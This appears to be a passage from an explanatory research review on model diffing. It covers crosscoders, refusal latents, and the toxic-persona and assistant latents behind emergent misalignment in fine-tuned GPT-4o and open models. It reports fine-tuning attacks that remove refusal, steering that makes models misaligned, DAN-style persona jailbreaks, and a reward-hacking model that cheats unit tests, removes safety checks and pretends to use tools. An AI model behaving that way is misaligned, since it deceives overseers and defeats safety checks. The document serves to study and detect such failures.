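- The *reconstruction ratio* uses the crosscoder's copy of each activation. If decoupling has occurred, another latent has already rebuilt the concept in the pretrained copy. With complete overlap, the ratio is 1.

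A chat-only latent counts as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The refusal latent in the example would fail the first test. The second limit is fairly generous, because a latent could meet it even if the pretrained model had the same concept at full strength on 40% of the tokens.

### BatchTopK and the number of survivors

A BatchTopK crosscoder addresses both problems by replacing the penalty on size with a direct limit on the number of active latents. For each batch of $n$ tokens, it ranks all latent activations by $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{pre}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, keeps the $nk$ largest and sets the others to zero. In the main Gemma experiment, $k$ was 100. Shortening a weak decoder no longer reduces a penalty, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. The limit also discourages decoupling, because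 a split feature takes two of the available places where a shared latent takes one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, with 73,728 latents each. By decoder norm alone, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents. Latent Scaling flagged 2,132 of them, about two thirds, for a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and the test flagged one. They repeated the comparison on other pairs:

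| Earlier model and fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: flagged as false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: flagged as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
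| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

On Gemma, the L1 crosscoder still had more unflagged latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder (1,044 against 133), but a ratio just under 0.6 is weak evidence of novelty. The BatchTopK crosscoder had more latents under stricter limits, with 979 against 201 at a limit of 0.4 and 301 against 13 at 0.2. Its list of "chat-only" latents is trustworthy but incomplete. Only 134 of its latents were above the norm cut-off, so the cut-off must have excluded hundreds that Latent Scaling rated as mostly specific to the chat model.

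The last two rows are the closest to a fine-tuning attack because they compare an already trained assistant or reasoning model with a copy that received further, narrower training. Nearly all the apparently new features in the L1 crosscoder were false. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed none, which could mean that the training created no features or that the crosscoder missed them. It could miss them because the ranking favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, ranks above an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried choosing the top latents separately for each model, but this mostly produced more decoupled latents.

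Later crosscoder designs reserve part of the dictionary in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, reserves part of it for latents exclusive to each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding relevant latents in all ten of its narrowly fine-tuned test models, while BatchTopK crosscoders found them in only some.

### The refusal latents that survived

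Five of the surviving BatchTopK latents concern refusal. The relative decoder norms below are converted to the scale used here:

| Latent | Active on | Relative decoder norm | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 7736 | Sensitive content in general | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | 0.86 | 0.25 |
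| 38009 | The end of an exchange in which the model refused | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The norms of these latents imply that each pretrained decoder is between about an eighth and a fifth as long as the chat decoder. "Chat-only" therefore describes a strong imbalance, and some trace of each feature may have existed before chat training.

The latents respond to different reasons for refusing. The stereotype latent was strongly active on a message expressing dislike of French people but stayed at zero on a question about how to build a bomb. Latent 7736 was active on both, and on questions about sex and about why men are evil. Latent 38009 tracks the refusal itself, whatever the request, and was active even after a refusal to say where Paris is. This variety fits Xue and colleagues' argument that safety training teaches a model particular cues for refusing. It also suggests that an attack could weaken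 refusal for one kind of request but not another, which an overall refusal rate would not show.

Minder and colleagues tested two of the latents by steering the chat model on a harmless question about how to make cheese. They added each latent's chat direction to the prompt's activations, then let the model answer normally. With latent 70149, at its highest activation in the validation data, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With latent 20384, which needed five times its highest activation, the model first warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed making cheese.

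Each direction can therefore start a refusal, and the stated reason matches the latent's label. This is good evidence that the labels are roughly right, but it comes from only two examples on one prompt. To learn whether refusal in the chat model depends on a latent, researchers would have to remove the latent while the model processes harmful requests. That experiment is more relevant to attacks, since they remove refusal.

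A broader test measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for. Minder and colleagues took the pretrained model's activation, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared this hybrid's predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The prompts were 512 chat interactions, so the results concern chat behaviour in general and provide little evidence about refusal.

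Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over nine tokens near the start, with almost the same result for both crosscoders. The crosscoders differed in how well the decoder norm predicted which latents were useful. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norms, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher norms reduced the divergence no more than those with lower norms, and sometimes less. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead did identify the useful ones.

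The crosscoder's dictionary still misses a lot. Over full answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it reconstructed. The crosscoder did much better at the start of an answer, which determines whether the model complies or refuses.

The choice of text also matters. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens, and the pretrained model's everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than using the better half of the latents. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the pretrained model, which may help explain why they found fewer chat-specific latents. Someone comparing an aligned model with an attacked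 copy has less reason to leave out the format, because both models have already been trained on it.

### Shared features that grow, shrink or turn

Exclusive latents are a small part of any crosscoder, so if fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing features, most of the change should be in the shared latents. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) classifies shared latents by relative decoder norm, defined as it is here, and by the angle between the two decoders. A shared latent counts as preserved if its decoder's length and direction barely change, amplified if the fine-tuned decoder is longer, attenuated if it is shorter, and redirected if it points in a clearly different direction.

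They used six methods to train three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on human preferences. The models were already instruction-tuned, and the training rewarded better answers in general, without a particular focus on refusal. The experiment therefore shows how further alignment changes an assistant, but doesn't include a pretrained model for comparison.

Alongside the crosscoders, they trained a linear classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers using the model's activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, its best accuracy was 84% before the extra training. It rose to 96% after KTO, which learns from answers individually marked as good or bad. It fell to 80% after direct preference optimization and to 79% after ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary training on good answers. PPO and SimPO left it almost unchanged.

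Sinha and colleagues attribute the two declines to different causes, reporting that direct preference optimization redirected shared features while ORPO attenuated them. If that is right, two models could lose the same readable signal for different reasons, and a monitor built on the original directions would fail on both. A monitor can recover a redirected feature by learning its new direction, but an attenuated feature leaves a weaker signal to detect.

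The comparison between methods has serious confounds. ORPO used ten times the learning rate of direct preference optimization and KTO, and it cut Llama's score on a general conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the attenuation may be part of a broader collapse in performance. The crosscoders also covered different layers for different methods, around layer 13 in Llama for direct preference optimization and around layer 25 for ORPO. Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoder latents were dead, meaning never active, and there were no causal tests of the rest.

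The cut-offs are a bigger problem for counting new features. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, every latent with a relative decoder norm above 0.5 counted as specific to the newly trained model. A latent with decoders of length 1.00 and 1.05 has a relative norm of 0.51 and would fall into that class, but Minder and colleagues' criterion requires the second decoder to be at least five times as long as the first. The scheme of norm and angle is good, but a cut-off of 0.5 excludes every amplified feature from the shared group, so the reported numbers of "aligned-only" features must include many that already existed and only grew stronger.

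### Claims that an attack created a harmful feature

Suppose an L1 crosscoder compares an aligned model with its attacked copy and finds a latent that is active on cruel advice, with a relative decoder norm of 1. The two narrow fine-tunings in the table above suggest that it would usually be false to claim that the attack created a cruelty feature. The aligned model may represent cruelty weakly, and the L1 penalty may have shrunk its decoder for this latent to zero. Or the aligned model may represent cruelty just as strongly through another latent, which the crosscoder lists as "lost".

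A BatchTopK crosscoder and low Latent Scaling ratios would rule out most such errors, but an attacked-only latent could still represent a concept that the aligned model represents in other contexts. For example, the aligned model may represent cruelty when it reads a villain's lines in a novel but not when it answers a medical question, while the attacked model represents it in both cases. An accurate crosscoder could then assign an attacked-only latent to cruelty on the medical questions. That latent would pass Latent Scaling, which is measured only on tokens where the latent is active.

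Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in which both models used the same features, but rarely at the same time. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive to one model or the other, in similar numbers for each. The researchers suggest that the same may happen with refusal in real models, because a pretrained model can have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and fine-tuning may tie a similar feature more closely to the content of the request. Minder and colleagues likewise say that their method cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one whose activation pattern has changed.

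Further evidence has to come from the aligned model. Researchers can run it on text where the concept clearly occurs, such as the villain's dialogue, and check whether its activations move along the supposedly new direction. They can also steer the aligned model with that direction. If steering makes it give cruel advice, its later layers could already act on that direction before the attack, so fine-tuning did not create the feature. A negative result is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning may have changed the direction of a feature the aligned model already had.

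The same errors can make an attack seem to have deleted a refusal feature that it only weakened. Minder and colleagues did not study pretrained-only latents in much detail, but in Gemma the L1 crosscoder had 1,437 of them and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 5, which suggests that many of the 1,437 were errors. The distinction matters for repairing an attacked model because a weakened refusal feature might respond to steering or a little retraining, while a deleted one would have to be learned again.

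## GPT-4o trained on bad advice: the toxic persona latent

Using a dictionary that contains only old features avoids false "new" ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an ordinary SAE on the pretrained model, then used it to compare the aligned model with copies they had fine-tuned on bad advice. Such an SAE can find old features that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, but it has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning created, so it would miss that feature or show it as a mixture of old ones. The latent with the most control over the attacked models' behaviour is active on the words of morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent.

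Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. People describe the training task as "writing insecure code" and the result as something like "being evil", but the first description gives no reason to expect the second. Wang and colleagues set out to explain the result, and hoped that the change in activations would point to a better description of what the model had learned.

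### Wrong answers in nine subjects

For code, they reused the Python requests from the original experiment and had GPT-4o write a secure and an insecure answer to each. For advice, GPT-4o wrote about 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Every question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. For example, one user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer suggests saline spray and a visit to a doctor. The obviously wrong answer suggests more time in the sauna, so that the body gets used to the heat. The subtly wrong answer suggests a daily aspirin beforehand, which thins the blood. A typical run updated all of GPT-4o's weights about 94 times, in batches of 64 examples.

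The misalignment score is the percentage of misaligned answers to 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. Ten prompts concern health, and the others include requests for quick money, questions about dangerous hobbies and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and grades of 4 and 5 count as misaligned. Answers that promote crime or show intent to harm or control people count as misaligned, but those that only express a wish for more power do not. If an answer is garbled, off topic, absurd or a refusal, the researchers sample another one, so the score covers only valid answers and a model that often refuses can still score high.

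The controls, trained on correct answers, scored zero. Models trained on wrong advice about mathematics, science, health or cars scored between 56% and 71%, and subtly wrong answers led to slightly higher scores on average than obviously wrong ones. The model trained on insecure code scored about 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute this lower score to how they generated the code data and to the model's tendency to answer ordinary questions with code, which does not count as misaligned.

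The ten health prompts overlap with the training data of the model trained on bad health advice, so part of its score may only reflect its having learned to give such advice. But the mathematics and science models scored at least as high, so this overlap can explain only a little of the overall result.

The loss of safety training does not explain it either. The researchers repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% before any fine-tuning, mostly because of a few specific failures, such as recommending suicide to users who asked about ordinary problems. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, it scored 63%, compared with 59% for the safety-trained version. With bad health advice, the two versions scored within a percentage point of each other.

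### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps:

1. Run the aligned model and an attacked copy on prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, encode both sets of activations with the SAE, and average each latent over all the tokens.
2. Rank the latents by activation shift, here $\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{attacked}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{aligned}}$. A latent's number is its place in this ranking, so latent #10 had the tenth largest rise.
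3. Steer with the highest-ranked latents. Add each direction to the aligned model's activations to see whether the behaviour appears, and subtract it from the attacked model's to see whether the behaviour goes away.
4. Interpret the latents that pass, mainly by reading the texts on which they are most active.

Step 2 measures each latent's shift from the aligned model and averages it over nine attacked models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. The benign controls were used only later, to check the latents that remained.

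The SAE has 2.1 million latents and keeps the 64 strongest on each token. It was trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer over 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The researchers took the 1,000 latents with the largest rises in the ranking and steered the aligned model with each at a strength of 0.4, which means adding a vector 40% as long as a typical activation in that layer. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tested each at strengths between 0.05 and 0.75. Strong steering can turn a model's answers into nonsense, so they chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then identified the ten latents that produced the most misalignment within that limit.

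Steering with latent #10 raised the aligned model's misalignment score from zero to 57%, about the same as fine-tuning on bad advice. The next four latents reached 43%, 38%, 23% and 15%, and the last five between 6% and 9%. Subtracting the latents from the attacked models' activations reduced misalignment, which is a useful second check because the researchers had picked the ten for their effect on the aligned model. With 1,000 candidates, some of the smaller effects might be partly due to chance, but chance can't explain the 57% score.

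Nine latents rose more than latent #10, the toxic persona latent, but none of them is among the final ten. The others on the final list ranked between 31st and 573rd. Ranking latents by how much they rose is a reasonable way to narrow the candidates, but someone who read only the top few and skipped the steering would have missed the latent that mattered most.

### Is latent #10 a character?

In pretraining text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In a public collection of real chats, it is most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Steering the aligned model with the latent made its answers sound like a cartoon villain's. Of the directions that make particular output tokens more likely, the closest to the latent's included those for "killing",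 "attackers" and "executions".

Much of this would also fit a general feature for malice or violence. To test whether the latent represents a character specifically, Wang and colleagues checked how well it distinguishes persona jailbreaks from other kinds. A persona jailbreak, of which "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") is the best known, tells the model to play someone without rules. Other jailbreaks present a harmful request as historical research or as part of a novel. The team collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests and had another model, o3-mini, pick out the persona jailbreaks. The latent's peak activation separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

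The second figure is the best evidence that the latent tracks a kind of character, but it is not conclusive. The test did not control for tone, and a prompt that describes a lawless character in detail may also be cruder than one about historical research.

A separate experiment that did not use the SAE supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In its reasoning, the original o3-mini often refers to its role as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for bad advice sometimes named another role, such as "AntiGPT", "DAN" or a "bad boy" persona. They did this more often than models rewarded for good advice, though in fewer than one in ten cases. A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its answer, but here it is consistent with the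 evidence from the latent.

### Sarcasm and other routes to misalignment

Most of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction. Latent #89 is active on long passages of sarcastically bad advice, latent #31 on sarcasm and satire in reported speech, and latent #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Others are active on lists of what not to do, understatement and scathing reviews. The directions of the four latents most related to sarcasm overlap only partly, with cosine similarities between 0.14 and 0.34. Latents #10 and #55 are almost at right angles (0.02), yet either can make the aligned model misaligned, so models can reach the same overall score in different ways.

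To see how these routes differ, the researchers used a wider set of 179 prompts that cover separate kinds of misbehaviour. They call the resulting list of scores a "misalignment profile". The table gives part of the profiles for three steered versions of the aligned model and two attacked models, in percent:

| Behaviour | Steered with #10 (toxic persona) | Steered with #31 (sarcasm and satire) | Steered with #55 (sarcasm in fiction) | Trained on subtly wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
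|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 38 | 23 | 60 | 20 |
| Power-seeking | 68 | 78 | 70 | 71 | 33 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 43 | 78 | 84 | 14 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34 | 59 | 69 | 92 | 22 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 22 | 18 | 83 | 12 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 39 | 59 | 0 | 2 |

No single latent reproduces the profile of any attacked model. The attacked models also differ from one another, sometimes in ways that are hard to explain. Models trained on wrong mathematics or science ranked job applicants incorrectly in about half to two thirds of tests, while those trained on wrong health or car advice almost never did. The model trained on insecure code wrote vulnerable code less often (32%) than any model in the comparison that was trained only on bad advice.

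The latents explain some of this variety. Obviously wrong advice tends to activate the sarcasm latents #31 and #55, and the models trained on it gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. Steering with latent #55 also produces the most absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice tends to activate the understatement latent instead, which makes sense for answers that play down a danger. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive and think connecting latents to particular behaviours may require tracing the model's computation in more detail.

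### The assistant features that fall

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up by Tom Dupré la Tour, applies the same procedure to the 1,000 latents that weakened most. Its main test is adding a latent back to the attacked models to see whether they recover.

Adding the latent that fell furthest, #−1, brought the misalignment score below 1% in every attacked model, with under 1% of answers incoherent. No other latent matched this. In web text, it is most active on practical explanations like those in consumer guides. In chats, it is more active than any other latent on the last formatting token before the assistant's reply. It is also among the latents that differ most between answers the model writes as an assistant and answers it writes as a user. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona"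 latent. Several other latents that restored good behaviour concern giving advice or answering questions, though the ten best also include one for obituaries and other sad news.

Subtracting many of these latents from the aligned model's activations produced little misalignment. The toxic persona latent and the sarcasm latents, however, can be used both to misalign the aligned model and to realign the misaligned one. OpenAI therefore describes the bad personas as causing misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it, and speculates that a model taking on any new persona must suppress its default one. The follow-up does not test that idea on harmless personas.

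It is less clear that the loss of the assistant feature causes the misalignment. Adding a vector 40% as long as the activation is a strong intervention that could override a bad persona without reversing whatever fine-tuning did. The weak effect of subtracting these latents also suggests that losing any one of them isn't enough to cause it.

### Why a narrow lesson would spread

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why training on bad advice about one subject leads to misbehavior on others. A model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character because doing so makes those answers more probable and so lowers the training loss. A character has many traits, so a model that takes on a bad character while learning to give bad car advice will also misbehave on other subjects.

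The experiments support the first premise well. The SAE learned only from the pretrained model, so latent #10, which is active on the speech of dubious characters, existed before fine-tuning. The SAE could not have found features that fine-tuning created, so the ranking alone cannot rule them out. But steering the aligned model with one existing direction was enough to make it as misaligned as the attacked models, so new features are not needed to explain the misalignment.

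To test the second premise, the researchers steered the aligned model with latent #10, without any fine-tuning, and measured its cross-entropy loss on each dataset. This loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the training answers, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token. Steering lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. The reductions were all below 0.1, so a typical token of a wrong answer became at most about 10% more probable. The change in loss also helps to tell wrong data from correct data before training, with a score of 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect.

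This shows that strengthening the persona would lower the training loss, but not that training works this way. A model could also lower its loss by learning to give bad advice only about cars, and the measurement does not explain why the model generalizes further. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates the latent. A more direct test is to block the persona directions during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* did this, and the misalignment disappeared.

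The reinforcement learning runs add some indirect support. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model is trained on thousands of complete wrong answers, written by a model instructed to get things wrong, and it might copy a general bad attitude from them. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a score for each of its own answers, which is very little information from which to learn a malicious persona. Misalignment still appeared in several subjects, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model already had a suitable representation to use.

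The steering results only partly support the third premise. Steering with a single direction produced power-seeking, illegal recommendations and harm to vulnerable users, as expected if the direction represents a character with many traits. But it produced no factual errors in the wider test, while the models trained on wrong advice made them 61% to 92% of the time. The toxic persona therefore explains the spread of the misbehaviour better than it explains the wrong answers, which the fine-tuning data taught directly and which supposedly activated the persona. Some of the sarcasm latents do cause factual errors, but at much lower rates than in the models trained on wrong advice. The full change probably involves several personas together with something more specific to giving wrong answers.

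### A signal before the bad answers

The average rise in latent #10's activation on the 44 prompts also perfectly separated models trained on wrong data from those trained on correct data in all nine subjects. Averaging over a single prompt was often enough to classify a model accurately, though prompts from the misalignment test worked better than unrelated ones.

The perfect score is less surprising because the researchers chose the latent using some of the same models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because the researchers didn't use them for the ranking or the steering, and the latent identified them too. But their training data came from the same generator and covered the same subjects as the obviously wrong advice, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

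Wang and colleagues also tested mixed datasets, keeping the size at 6,000 examples and varying the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared when subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the data, or when insecure code made up 75%. Latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. A developer could use this as an early warning, but would first need to know how much the latent varies between harmless fine-tuning runs, since that variation might cause false alarms. The sarcasm latents were less useful here because they did not all rise as the share of bad data grew.

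The latent also rose in a model whose fault was of another kind. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat on unit tests, the automatic checks a program has to pass, for example by editing or skipping the tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The model scored zero for misalignment, but it was worse than a control trained on honest solutions in three other tests:

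- It removed safety checks that stood in the way of its objective in 46% of cases, against 23% for the control.
- It pretended to have used tools it did not have in 18% of cases, against 7%.
- It made up facts about events after its training data ended in 8% of cases, against 4%.

Latent #10 was more active in the cheating model than in the control, though less than in the broadly misaligned models. Steering with it did not increase pretended tool use, so it was a poor indicator of what exactly had gone wrong. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure on the cheating model, they found a latent for deception, and steering with that one did increase pretended tool use.

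Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers, even good ones, sometimes raised both its misalignment score and its rate of incoherent answers, but latent #10 was not very active in these models. The researchers think the models were producing garbled text, a small part of which happened to be nasty, rather than showing emergent misalignment. Below the researchers' usual limit on incoherence, misalignment was under 1%. The latent's low activation correctly indicated no emergent misalignment, but anyone relying on it alone would have missed that the models were damaged.

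### Repairing the model with correct answers

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the main test. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code, which scored 17.7% before the reversal, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, the score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to insecure code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The paper gives the number of examples as 120, although 35 steps of four make 140.

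The repair is less complete than these scores suggest. Other kinds of misbehaviour took longer to decline, and some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its latent #10 did not return to its original level. Correct data from the original subject seems to undo more of the bad training, while correct data from another subject seems mainly to stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

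### Working without the test prompts

An auditor looking for an unknown fault cannot start from prompts that bring it out, so Wang and colleagues tried replacing the 44 test prompts with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. In the new ranking, the toxic persona latent was 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the final ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

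A person could read the top texts of 100 latents in a reasonable time and would probably notice one that is active on the speech of villains. But this ranking is an average over nine attacked models, and an auditor would usually have only one. The variant also requires the fine-tuning data, which a company that sells fine-tuning has but an outsider examining a downloaded model generally does not. It replaces only the first half of the procedure, because testing a latent by steering still requires a way to recognize the bad behaviour.

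The researchers acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They knew the behaviour in advance, it appeared often, and a grader could easily recognize it. The fine-tuning was brief and its data narrow, so the harmful change was likely to be among the largest differences between the two models. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment, because it requires access to GPT-4o's activations. However, Vetter and colleagues have used a similar approach on open models, and others have found directions that control misalignment in such models without an SAE. Longer and more varied training could be harder to study, because it might change a model's representations so much that an SAE from the pretrained model no longer fits them. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers might then need a crosscoder.

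## Four open-weight models: which features rise and which fall

Anyone can run a comparison like OpenAI's on models with public weights and public dictionaries. Vetter and colleagues did so in August 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. As in GPT-4o, training on bad advice strengthened latents for bad characters and weakened latents for the helpful assistant. But among the latents they tested, the size of a latent's rise did not predict its effect under steering.

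### Twelve attacked models and twelve controls

The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers in three domains (medicine, law and security) and trained a benign control for each. Every training set had 5,400 examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the dataset's creators had filtered out openly harmful answers. Every run used LoRA, one pass through the data and the same random seed.

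To measure misalignment, they sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

| Model | Latents in dictionary | Main layer studied | Misaligned: medical | Misaligned: legal | Misaligned: security |
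|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 11 of 32 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131,000 | 15 of 28 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 20 of 42 | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 31 of 62 | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

With 240 answers per model, sampling error alone is five or six percentage points either way. Many of the differences in the table could therefore be due to chance.

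A latent's activation shift is its average activation in the attacked model minus its average activation in the control, on the same 44 prompts. The researchers average within each prompt first, so that long prompts do not count more than short ones, and exclude the system prompt (the fixed instructions placed before a conversation).

Subtracting the control works best when the two datasets contain answers to the same questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* collected 41 datasets reported to cause emergent misalignment and found matched good and bad answers in 30 of them.

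The subtraction gives the effect of training on bad answers minus the effect of training on good ones, so either can shift a latent. For example, if training on sound medical advice makes a model more attentive to people in crisis, a crisis latent would have a negative shift even if training on bad advice did not change it.

### What the ranked lists contain

Between 7% and 27% of the latents, depending on the model and layer, shifted at all. The training may have affected more than this, because a latent that doesn't activate on any of the 44 prompts in either model has a shift of exactly zero, even if the training changed its behavior on other prompts. A small fraction of the latents accounted for most of the total shift.

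Vetter and colleagues then read the labels of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. The majority had nothing to do with safety. They tracked the structure of a conversation, the layout of the prompt or particular tokens. Among the rest, the same kinds of latent rose in all four models:

- Jailbreak latents are active on requests to drop the model's restrictions. One in Llama responds to "DAN" prompts.
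- Sarcasm latents are active on mockery and exaggerated praise.
- Manipulation latents are active on tactics for controlling people, such as gaslighting.
- Role-play latents are active on text that gives the model a part to play other than the assistant.

The falling latents concern refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. The fall in refusal latents is a side effect, since the fine-tuning data train the model to give bad advice rather than to comply with harmful requests. These patterns were clearest in the middle layers. The latents that changed in early layers mostly concerned the structure of the prompt, and those in later layers the structure of the output.

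### Testing the candidates by steering

The researchers chose about 30 latents with relevant-sounding labels from each model's list. They added each latent's direction, at several strengths, to the activations of models without the harmful training. They then recorded the highest misalignment rate reached with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

Steering with 25 of the 126 candidate latents produced misalignment: nine in Gemma 3, seven in Gemma 2, five in Qwen and four in Llama. Most of the effects were small, and only six latents raised the share of misaligned answers above 20%. The strongest latent in Gemma 3 is labelled "harmful jailbreak persona" and is active on attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning and 12.5% with the next strongest Gemma 3 latent. The model called itself a harmful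 assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical.

This is the closest match to GPT-4o's toxic persona latent, but latents for other characters also work. One Gemma 2 latent, for megalomaniacal declarations, produced answers like "One world, one people, all worshipping me", and another produced lectures on how men and women should behave. In Llama and Qwen, no single latent matched the highest rate from fine-tuning.

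The table gives six of the 25 latents that worked. A rank of 1 means the largest rise in that domain. The last column shows the effect of subtracting each latent from the model trained on bad medical advice.

| Latent | Model | Rank by rise (medical, legal, security) | Misaligned when added | Medical model when subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | Gemma 3 | 120, 87, 92 | 62% | 35% → 5% |
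| Megalomaniacal declarations | Gemma 2 | 74, 174, 330 | 36% | 28% → 0.4% |
| Abusive control language | Llama | 3, 5, 43 | 21% | 23% → 7% |
| Machiavellian strategist | Qwen | 645, 107, 1,430 | 16% | 25% → 4% |
| Sarcastic praise | Gemma 2 | 4, 4, 5 | 10% | 28% → 14% |
| AI colonization of space | Gemma 3 | 21, 142, 87 | 4% | 35% → 4% |

The paper gives two starting rates for the Qwen medical model, 20.7% and 25.4%. The last column uses 25.4%, the rate reported with the subtraction results.

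Adding back latents that had fallen worked about as well as subtracting harmful ones. A latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate from 27.5% to 1.3% in the Gemma 2 medical model, one for safety and consent warnings cut it from 20.7% to 2.5% in the Qwen medical model, and an assistant-role latent cut it from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama. In most cases the repair also worked in the other domains, though models trained on bad security advice were harder to fix. Neither method made the models more coherent.

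OpenAI found a similar repair in GPT-4o, but also found that removing the assistant latents from an aligned model did little harm. Vetter and colleagues do not report that reverse test, so their results do not show whether losing these latents helps cause the misalignment.

### Why a large rise need not mean a large effect

Across all four models, a candidate latent's rank did not correlate with how well it induced misalignment. Gemma 2's sarcastic praise latent ranked in the top five in every domain but reached only 10% misalignment, while the jailbreak persona latent ranked around 100th and reached 62%. Qwen's strongest latent was outside the top 200 in the medical and security domains, so an auditor with only one of those two models would have stopped reading the list long before reaching it.

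A little algebra makes this less mysterious. For small changes, a latent's contribution to a change in behaviour is roughly a product:

$$\text{contribution}_i \approx \Delta_i \times s_i$$

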